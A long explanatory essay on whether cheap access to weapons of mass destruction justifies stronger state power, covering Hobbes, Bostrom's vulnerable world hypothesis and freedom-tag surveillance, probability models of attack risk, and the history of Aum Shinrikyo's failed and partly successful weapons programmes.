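# Whether widespread access to destructive capability strengthens the case for strong state governance

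## What is the argument, and what does a strong state mean in it?

One of the oldest justifications of the state is protection. People who could otherwise kill or rob one another accept a common authority that keeps the peace among them. In a modern version of the argument, advances in biotechnology, robotics and computing may be putting destructive capability within reach of small groups, meaning individuals or non-state groups of up to a few dozen people. Destructive capability is the practical ability to cause deaths or damage on a large scale. It requires knowledge, materials, skill and a means of delivery, so someone who has only read a recipe does not have it. Proponents conclude that if small groups do gain this capability, people will need a stronger state than before, because nothing else could stop such a group in time.

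### Hobbes on equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had lived through his country's slide into civil war, gave the classic statement of the protection argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He begins by arguing that people are more equal than they seem, despite differences in strength and wit, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. The lecturer's notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* suggest thinking of this equality as a threshold: some people are much better at killing than others, but everyone is able enough to do it, so nobody is safe.

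From there Hobbes quickly arrives at war. People who can each hope to win will compete for the same things. They distrust one another, and the most reasonable course for a distrustful person is to strike first. Some also fight over reputation. Another page of the Pomona College notes treats the problem of distrust as a game in which two people each choose to strike or wait. From best to worst, the outcomes for each person are striking while the other waits, both waiting, both striking, and waiting while the other strikes. If these are given illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, striking is better by one point whatever the other person does, so both strike and get 2 when they could have had 3. If a state punishes anyone who strikes with a penalty worth more than one point, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other person does.

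The penalty deters only people who expect to suffer it and mind suffering it. Hobbes assumes that nearly everyone does. Fear of death comes first in his list of the passions that incline people to peace, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists among his assumptions that people generally "shun death". So each person has reason to give up the right to do whatever he judges necessary for his own safety, provided the others give it up too. Hobbes adds that if they refuse, nobody is bound to disarm alone and become their prey.

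### From one victim to thousands

A weak man in Hobbes's world could murder a king in his sleep. To destroy a town he needed an army, which meant persuading a great many people who were themselves afraid to die. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would remove that requirement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a history in which a battery, some metal and some glass had turned out to be enough for a nuclear bomb. (The hypothesis of his title is that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger.)

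Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill strangers given the means, in a country of 60 million. If each of those 60 people can kill one victim, the country suffers 60 murders, which is terrible but does not force it to rethink how it governs itself. If each can kill a thousand, the toll is 60,000, even though people are no more willing to kill than before.

The wider equality is also lopsided. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes’s International Political Thought*, describes Hobbes's people as having "an equal capacity to kill and get killed". Vulnerability gives people a reason to bargain. An attacker who can stay hidden, or who intends to die, has much less reason to bargain, and his potential victims cannot deter him by threatening to retaliate.

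Hobbes is awkward to use here because, on his theory, the obligation to obey a state ends when the state stops protecting people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) apply the point to new technology, arguing that governments that can no longer protect their citizens will lose their legitimacy. They ask whether mass empowerment could leave "the Leviathan toothless". Widespread access therefore gives people more reason to want a protector while making it harder for any protector to succeed. A reviewer at American University finds Wittes and Blum still confident that the state will remain a primary actor in security, but that confidence needs separate support, because a greater need for protection does not show that anyone can supply it.

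### The five premises

Written out in full, the modern argument has five premises:

1. Access: small groups are gaining mass destructive capability.
2. Intent: some of them would use it.
3. Insufficiency: deterrence and existing defences would not stop them.
4. Efficacy: a stronger state would stop them.
5. Cost: the added state power does less harm than it prevents.

Bostrom's paper is a modern source for the first four, at least as possibilities. He suggests that do-it-yourself biology tools might one day let anybody with basic training kill millions. He expects any large population to contain an "apocalyptic residual", his term for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. States cannot now reliably watch for and intercept such people, but he thinks they could with greatly expanded preventive policing, which means stopping an attack before it happens.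 He treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, and he leaves the cost premise open too, since other considerations would have to be weighed. He presumes that even people deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. But surveillance is necessary only if no milder measure would do, and it is worth having only if it works.

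Hobbes, by contrast, was sure that the burdens of even the most oppressive government are "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) beside the miseries of civil war. Jones and Tian find this lesser-evil argument in all three of his major political works. John Locke, writing a generation later, disagreed, and thought it better to live without government than under the arbitrary power of an absolute ruler.

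Rejecting any one of the five premises blocks the conclusion. If small groups cannot get the means, or nobody who gets them wants to use them, the state faces no new danger. If deterrence and present defences already stop the attacks, the state is already strong enough. If a stronger state would also miss the attackers, its extra power would not help, and if it would harm more people than it saved, strengthening it would not be justified. People might still want a strong state for other reasons, such as its courts or hospitals, but they would need a different argument.

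The premises are also matters of degree, and a rough inequality helps to show how they combine. Let *n* be the number of small groups that have the means in some period, *q* the share that would use them if nothing stood in the way, *s* the share of those that deterrence and existing defences would fail to stop, *e* the share of the remainder that a stronger state would stop, and *L* the average number of deaths in a successful attack. Let *C* be the harm from the added state power, measured in the same units. The argument succeeds when

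*n* × *q* × *s* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

If any factor on the left is zero, the expected benefit is zero and the argument fails. Moderate doubts also compound, since halving the estimates of *n*, *q*, *s* and *e* cuts the expected benefit to a sixteenth. A large enough *L* can make up for that, so the result depends heavily on how many people one attack could kill. The inequality is a simplification. For instance, a state that frightens or humiliates its citizens may raise *q*, and deaths are a poor unit for measuring lost liberty.

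### Four things people mean by "strong"

The word "stronger" can easily make the efficacy premise true by definition. Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, gives the example of analysts who blamed the Afghan insurgency of 2006 on the Afghan state's low capacity. He points out that "capacity" here could only mean the capacity to prevent insurgencies, so the explanation is circular. Likewise, the claim that a strong state would stop a bioterrorist is empty if "strong" just means able to stop bioterrorists. Kocher suggests naming something that an observer can check separately, such as revenue, the training of officials or the size of the police.

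Writers on the subject use "strong" in at least four senses. One is scope, the range of things a state tries to do. Another is capacity, its ability to carry out its decisions by taxing, gathering information, administering and enforcing. Fukuyama (2004), in *State-Building*, separates the two because they often diverge. The Soviet state tried to run almost everything, but a huge black market and widespread corruption showed that it enforced its rules less well than outsiders had believed. New Zealand, by contrast, gave up functions from the 1980s and got better at those it kept. Capacity also varies from task to task within one state. Fukuyama observes that too many governments in the developing world are good at jailing journalists but cannot register a business or keep the capital's streets safe.

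A third sense is freedom from checks. If no court or parliament can block a ruler, he can act quickly and use repression more freely than an elected government can. Kocher cites studies in which the most authoritarian states were fairly resistant to the outbreak of civil war. This is some evidence for strength in this sense, but it applies poorly to small groups, because repression can disrupt the wide recruiting that a rebellion needs, while a dozen people in a rented laboratory don't need to recruit anyone.

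The fourth sense comes from *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), in which the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. This definition concerns the right to use force, so an ordinary murder leaves the monopoly intact as long as people regard it as a crime. A state could hold an undisputed monopoly of legitimate force and still fail to stop six people from destroying its capital. Repeated attacks might well erode the state's claim, but the direct threat from cheap weapons is to its practical ability to prevent violence.

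### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) drew the distinction that matters most for the argument, between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and implement its decisions throughout its territory. A modern state can tax income at source, call up records on nearly everyone and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. The emperors of Rome and China could order a subject's death on a whim, but they lacked this reach and could carry out the order only if someone could find him.

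Because the two kinds of power vary independently, they give four combinations. Mann offers them as ideal types, which real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: a medieval European kingdom | Bureaucratic: modern Britain |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

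The five premises call for infrastructural power, specifically the ability to find a few people anywhere in the territory before they act, or to keep them from getting what they need. *State Infrastructural Power*, an article on measuring Mann's concept, distinguishes the central state's capabilities, the state's territorial reach, and its effects on society. Reach matters at least as much as central capability here, because a well-funded agency in the capital is little use if it cannot monitor a remote province. The state's scope would have to grow in a few areas, such as laboratory inspection, but the premises do not require it to run industries such as steel.

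It is harder to settle whether the argument also needs despotic power. Hobbes thought the sovereign's power had to be undivided and unlimited, because he expected any division or limit to end in paralysis or civil war. Mann's cases suggest otherwise. Britain, which he calls "despotically weak", mobilised its society for the Second World War more fully than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. But mobilising a willing public differs from finding a few people who are hiding, so the comparison is limited evidence. The two kinds of power can also reinforce each other. Mann expects more infrastructural power to make despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in democracies. The abstract of *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can become a vehicle for despotic ends, especially in wartime. At a minimum, getting from "the state must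 be able to find attackers" to "the state must be free of courts and parliaments" requires a further premise.

### The bodies in between

So far the argument has had two characters, the state and the small group. Most people's lives also run through intermediate institutions, the bodies that stand between the individual and the state: unions, churches, clubs, professions, trade associations and companies. Civil society, in the sense used from here on, is the voluntary, non-commercial part of these. (Mann uses the term more broadly, for every power grouping based outside the state.)

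Intermediate institutions may do some of the state's work. Medieval European rulers governed largely through magnates, clerics and towns, which supplied and controlled the means of government themselves. Bostrom proposes a comparable arrangement for synthetic DNA, in which a small number of closely monitored providers would make it to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. The state would oversee these companies, which would check their customers. If companies and professions can do this well, the insufficiency premise is weaker than it looks, and the argument may call for only a modest increase in state power.

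They may also hinder the state. Mann considers capitalist democracies strong against individuals and weaker groups but weak against dominant ones, so a powerful industry might delay or soften rules that a lone hobbyist would have to obey. Such resistance makes the state less effective when it blocks a useful safeguard, but reduces the harm from having a strong state when it blocks an abuse.

Congregations and clubs may also shelter the people the state is looking for. Hobbes's weak man could kill the strong one "by confederacy", and confederates need a place to meet and learn whether they can trust one another. A congregation or club provides one, and loyal members may be slow to report a friend. But they may also be the first to notice that he has changed, well before any official could.

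## Why would cheap weapons of mass destruction call for a stronger state?

Friends and fellow worshippers can only report what they notice. If anyone could build a terrible weapon at home from ordinary materials, there might be almost nothing to notice, and the case for a stronger state looks most compelling in that situation. Bostrom makes that case with an alternative history of the atomic bomb, which he uses to reject the milder remedies one by one.

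### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb could be made with just glass, metal and a battery.

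Szilard sees that he must keep the idea secret, but he can't do it alone. His colleagues will ignore a request to stop publishing unless he explains the reason, and explaining it spreads the idea. Suppose he wins over Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away. Physics departments close, and their idle students speculate about the danger until some guess correctly. One shows off by telling a friend, another publishes on principle, and scientists abroad work it out for themselves.

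The government could then try to ban the ingredients. Banning metal would be impractical. It could ban glass and batteries, but broken panes would lie around the countryside for years and people would hide batteries. Several cities would already have been destroyed, so voters would tolerate harsh measures. Enforcement would require paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution of anyone found with banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

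The physics of fission made all of this impossible, but nobody knew that in 1933. The story shows how much the world's safety from nuclear terrorism depends on the scarcity of weapons-grade uranium. Nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. Treaties have helped, but they work by controlling a scarce material. The energy itself is cheap, as Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The amount released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

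### The hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from the story by picturing invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people who have drawn a ball cannot put it back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

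- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security interests at stake.
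- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Even the best-governed countries are "semi-anarchic" by this definition, since none of them manages to prevent every murder.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants a harm just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Even so, an attack that killed a million people, far worse than any act of terrorism so far, would fall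 well short of it. Somebody could therefore reject the hypothesis and still think that small groups are dangerous enough to justify a more capable state.

### How easy, and how destructive

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the people willing to cause mass destruction with it make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. The less destructive each use is, the more people must use the technology to cause that devastation. One nuclear bomb would not be enough, so hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that hundreds would, and they wouldn't have to coordinate. Some would act out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what happens, and after the first city everyone would know that it was possible. He compares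 them to malicious hackers, who have already disabled city services for ransom, but grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

In "moderately easy nukes", the bomb is harder to build, and five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. A rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a year's work by the same five people produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. That clearly does count, and Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years in such a world. The work is equally hard in both scenarios, but hundreds of teams would have to succeed with the bomb to do the damage that one could do with the pathogen. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and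 al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The next section covers how close such groups have come.

Bostrom describes three other types, which have little to do with small groups. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as they would if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker. In Type-2b, huge numbers of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology accidentally causes a catastrophe, for example a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. Better domestic policing would not solve the Type-2a problem and might make it worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on effective government to tax, conscript and persuade.

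### The remedies he rejects

Giving up technology altogether is one possible protection against a Type-1 black ball, but it would mean ending invention everywhere, which Bostrom considers so harmful that it would be an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours giving up particular lines of work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and would like protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they guard against. But developing them first doesn't help if attackers keep a permanent advantage.

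Another approach is to change what people want. Persson's *Unfit for the Future*, which summarizes the book of the same name he wrote with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, starts from the claim that people can harm one another more easily than they can benefit one another, and can kill more easily than they can save a life. Raising an adult takes twenty years of food, schooling and medical care, but a stranger can kill that adult in a second. Technology has increased both powers, but the power to harm was much greater to begin with. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people need better moral motivation, with the help of drugs and genetic methods if necessary, and that liberal states may meanwhile have to give up some privacy. According to a *Book Review* in the journal *Humana.Mente*, the underlying worry is that liberal democracies make great targets and find it harder to keep watch as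 technological knowledge and power spread.

The asymmetry is real, but it matters only in proportion to the number of people who want to exploit it, and most people don't. Bostrom objects instead that improving people's motives would achieve very little unless nearly everyone's improved. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Halving the number of attackers would reduce the danger by much less than half, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. He suggests spreading one's uncertainty evenly across orders of magnitude, so that the number required is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, and the number required could be anything from one to well above 8,000. From 1 to 8,000 is about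 3.9 tenfold steps, and halving the residual to 4,000 removes 0.3 of a step. The chance that there are enough attackers therefore falls by only about 8 per cent (0.3 ÷ 3.9), since in most cases where 8,000 would be enough, 4,000 would be too.

However, while a technology is new and difficult, perhaps only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening job applicants could then cut the risk noticeably for a few years.

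The remaining options fare no better as general solutions:

- Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Bostrom adds that when many people can each decide whether to publish, the chance that somebody will approaches certainty as their number grows. Drawing attention to a secret can also backfire. When scientists debated whether to withhold some bird flu results, the row may have given those results more publicity than ordinary publication would have.
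- Restricting materials works well for real nuclear weapons, but it cannot work if the ingredients are already in every kitchen.
- Deterrence fails against people who will accept any punishment, even if the police were certain to catch every one of them afterwards.

### The freedom tag

For Bostrom, the remaining option is preventive policing, in which states watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. Whether this could work depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer could tell it apart from innocent activity. He thinks that full use of existing technology could already deal with much of the Type-1 range.

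To show what the extreme version might look like, he describes a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both programs and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

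If the price of the monitoring described in the vignette fell to around $140 per person per year, states could monitor everyone alive for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Bostrom thinks the system could even save money by reducing ordinary crime and the cost of courts and prisons. He also considers cheaper and cruder measures. States might require only people on a list of heightened concern to wear tags. After the loss of a few great cities, the public might also support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

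Huemer (2020), a philosopher better known for defending anarchism, gives a reason why someone who values liberty might consider a stronger state. Soviet-bloc countries had very little crime, he argues, because everyone feared a state that constantly spied on them, but the poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this benefit. On his account, that was true only because an individual criminal couldn't do much damage, and only governments could kill more than a few thousand people. If technology gives individuals that power, the crime a free society tolerates becomes far more harmful, even if liberty is as valuable as ever.

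The freedom tag would also have to be used in every country. In the bio-doom scenario, a team could rent a laboratory in the one country that had declined to install the system, and the pathogen would spread to the rest. Bostrom accepts this and calls for strong global governance as well, comparing a state that refuses on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Because a country that strengthened only its own police would remain exposed, the argument for protecting citizens from one another extends to authority over other governments.

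He also doubts that states could wait for proof of the danger before acting. A monitoring system of this kind would take years to build, but a blogger could turn a published laboratory result into a recipe in an afternoon, leaving states hours or days to respond. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

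Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance because they are already well known. Critics often miss how conditional his case is. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom never calls for mass surveillance as things stand. Bostrom calls it necessary given a certain kind of black ball, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use. He says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, so someone who gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance should discount that reason accordingly.

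The power he asks for is also narrow, since the state would only need to suppress, very reliably, acts that nearly everyone condemns. But a state could use the cameras that help it find bomb-makers to find dissidents too, so a separate section discusses the danger of tyranny.

Nielsen, a physicist, finds it far from clear that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties as good as those people have now. He is encouraged that many obvious improvements remain untried, because governments have built most surveillance systems with little outside oversight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests one such improvement, in which AI programs would do the monitoring and then have their memories wiped. The paper describes such privacy guarantees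 as probably feasible but lists the design as an open research question. Wiping memories would prevent officials from building up files on people, but it would not limit what officials told the programs to look for.

### How good would the policing have to be?

A little probability theory shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Let *N* be the number of people able to attack and *p* the chance that each of them would. If they decide independently, the chance that none attacks is (1−*p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one attempt is

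1 − (1−*p*)^*N*.

Suppose each person capable of using a weapon of mass destruction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting to use one. With 10,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1 per cent. With a million it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is over 99.99 per cent.

Now suppose that the police intercept a share *r* of attempts, again independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1−*p*(1−*r*))^*N*, which gives these results for the same *p*:

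| People able to attack | No interception | 90% intercepted | 99% intercepted | 99.9% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

If ten million people could each devastate civilisation and about ten of them try, a police force that stops nine in ten attempts still leaves a more than even chance of devastation. To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, it could miss no more than about one attempt in a thousand. If about ten people try every year, a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. Keeping the total to 1 per cent over that period would mean missing no more than about one attempt in 50,000. Only about 500 attempts would occur in those fifty years, so a state could stop every one and still not know whether it was reliable enough.

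The logarithmic reasoning that made halving the residual look pointless also applies to policing, since stopping half of all attackers has the same effect as halving their number. In the 8,000-person illustration, police would have to stop about 99 per cent of attackers just to halve the risk. Bostrom's demand for "extremely high reliability" is consistent with this, but it means his argument gives little support to a modest increase in state power, such as a somewhat larger security service, which would hardly help in the worst scenarios. A nearly perfect security service may be out of reach.

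Less deadly attacks are another matter. If each success kills a thousand people, or even a million, stopping 90 per cent of attempts prevents 90 per cent of the deaths, and ordinary improvements are well worth having. Easy nukes fall somewhere in between. With 8,000 attackers worldwide, stopping 99 per cent would still leave 80 ruined cities. That would be the worst disaster in history, though to reach 1.2 billion deaths each city would have to lose 15 million people. (The economic half of the definition might well be met.)

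The formula also shows a weakness in how Bostrom eliminates the alternatives. He asks whether each remedy would be a general solution by itself, and none would, but the effects of partial remedies multiply. Suppose that controls on equipment reduce the number of capable people (*N*) from ten million to one million, that screening those people cuts *p* to one in ten million, and that the police stop 90 per cent of attempts. The chance of a success is then about 1 per cent, the same as 99.9 per cent interception would achieve without the other two measures. Bostrom would not object to trying this, since he recommends background checks, monitoring in laboratories and tighter checks on customers. But he would reply that the combination is unavailable when the weapon is made of glass and batteries, because nobody can then reduce *N*. So whether the combination is available depends largely on whether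 a dangerous technology has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine, service or skill that an attacker needs and that few suppliers control.

All of these numbers assume that people act independently, but real attackers copy one another, join the same movements and read the same manuals. If a million people always acted in blocs of 100, there would be only 10,000 separate decisions. With each bloc's chance still at one in a million, the risk of any attempt would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but attacks would come a hundred at a time and might overwhelm the police. Copying can also raise *p* after the first attack.

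Uncertainty about *p* matters at least as much. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with ten million capable people the chance of an attempt falls from near certainty under the simple formula to 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that nobody would try.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same kind of model to whole civilisations. Sotos is a physician, and he was interested in why nobody has heard from aliens. He writes the chance that a civilisation survives for *y* years as

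*C*(*y*) = (1−*P*)^(*Ey*),

where *E* is the number of people, coalitions or states that hold the means to end it and *P* is the yearly chance that each will use them. The first use is always fatal. The median lifespan works out at about 0.7/(*EP*) years. He puts *E* at roughly 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, so a median of a thousand years requires each of them to have less than about a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending the world. If *E* rose to 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, the median would be 700 years, but the risk would reach 1 per cent within ten.

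To see how large *E* might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a medical database, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If all 180,000 people had a civilisation-ending method and *P* were one in ten million, the median lifespan would be about 39 years. These people are skilled, but they have no such method, and Sotos says that far fewer than 180,000 engineer organisms. His model shows how quickly the danger would grow if a method appeared, but it isn't evidence that one will. He accounts for defence, which lowers *E* if it works, and is unsure whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring *P* to zero.

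The result also depends on the assumption that one attack ends everything. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos summarises, assumes ten billion people, 2 per cent population growth, and a one-in-ten-million chance each year that any given person releases a pathogen that kills about half the population. It gives a mean of 8,000 years before extinction. That figure is little reassurance, because ten billion people at that rate would make about a thousand releases in the first year. For most of the 8,000 years, presumably only a small remnant is alive, and it survives because potential attackers have died along with everyone else.

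### Is the danger actually growing?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a 2018 draft of Bostrom's paper in a blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He is sceptical of the belief, held by many people in technology, that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers. He has never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons could be under ideal conditions. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors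 can do.

A commenter on the post objected that thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal, and claimed that the Soviet collapse had left many nuclear weapons unguarded. This is a fair point about cost, but a weaker one about outcomes, because no group is known to have obtained a bomb.

Nielsen has a better reply, though he was not writing about Hanson. New weapons usually come from understanding, which tells people where to look. The fact that nobody has stumbled on a cheap way to cause mass destruction would be good evidence that none exists only if people searched at random. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would "never go off". A chart of explosive power up to 1938 would have supported him. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust.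 Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames, so they have every reason to think their world is safe. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they have learned enough chemistry, they might set the whole surface alight with a spark and a little oxygen, though Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations.

However, this reasoning would protect the hypothesis from almost any evidence. Nielsen concedes that it is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent, along with whatever defences exist at the time. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks nuclear weapons and pandemics should make people cautious about assuming the friendly end. That seems right, but it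 does not establish how probable the hypothesis is, and without a probability nobody can say how much surveillance Bostrom's argument justifies.

Hanson worries about this kind of reasoning. He suspects that very unlikely disasters make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. People can always describe extreme scenarios that call for more government and others, such as a permanent world tyranny, that call for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that governments have handled extreme scenarios badly before, citing their response to fears about nanotechnology. The best reply available to Bostrom is that a society that waits for good evidence may get it from the first attack. That is a strong reason to prepare early where preparation is cheap and easy to undo, but a much weaker reason to make everyone wear a camera.

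## How close are small groups to mass destruction, and how many would attempt it?

Hanson asked for a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. The available evidence is patchier, and includes one well-documented terrorist programme, a laboratory trial with beginners, tests of AI models on simulated computer networks, and forty years of records of terrorist attacks. This evidence is easier to interpret if we split destructive capability into five parts. An attacker has to know what to do, get the materials, have the hands-on skill, produce enough of the weapon, and deliver it to the victims. A new technology may make one of these almost effortless while leaving the rest as hard as ever, and failing at any one usually ruins an attack.

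### Aum Shinrikyo

No other known non-state group has tried as hard to build chemical and biological weapons as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed its programmes from interviews and correspondence with leading members, some on death row (*オウム真理教*, 2012, the Japanese edition of a study first published in English as *Aum Shinrikyo*).

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, 390 of whom had cut off their families and handed over everything they owned. Asahara lectured at universities, and many recruits came from them. The half-dozen people at the centre of the weapons work included a physics graduate who had done research at a steel company, a doctor, a virologist who had given up his postgraduate studies, and a chemist with a master's degree.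 Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there.

The cult became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally died during training, and the leaders secretly burned his body to avoid a scandal. A few months later they strangled a friend of his who knew about it and wanted to leave. In November 1989 six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the families of recruits, along with his wife and one-year-old son. They left an Aum badge at the scene, but the police took sixteen days to visit the cult, and by then Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany.

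Asahara and 24 followers then stood for parliament in February 1990, in a campaign that cost about $7 million. He won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and ordered his scientists to make botulinum toxin.

Over the next few months the cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that it believed to be poisonous. It sprayed the liquid from trucks 20 to 40 times, at targets including the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, releasing tonnes of material in and around Tokyo, and again hurt nobody. It had started from a harmless vaccine strain, which its chief biologist apparently hoped to make deadly. The cult also bought land in Australia to look for uranium.

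Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons effort would have failed even if it had obtained a dangerous organism. In his view, the cult would have struggled to grow the organism, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have made few outsiders ill with its crude spraying. Al-Qaeda got less far. It set up a small anthrax laboratory in Afghanistan, apparently never obtained a dangerous strain, and lost the site when American-led forces invaded in 2001.

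Aum had more success with chemistry. In the summer of 1993, its chemist made 10 to 20 grams of the nerve agent sarin in just under a month. The cult then set out to make 70 tonnes. The United Nations later estimated that the factory and its contents cost $30 million. About a hundred members worked there, but the factory never produced any usable sarin. Danzig and his colleagues originally thought it had made a little, but corrected this in their second edition.

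Aum Shinrikyo made all the sarin it killed people with in small laboratory batches. In June 1994 the cult released some from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were about to rule on a case against it. A breeze carried the gas towards neighbouring flats, and eight people died, but the judges survived. The police suspected a local man because they found weedkiller in his home.

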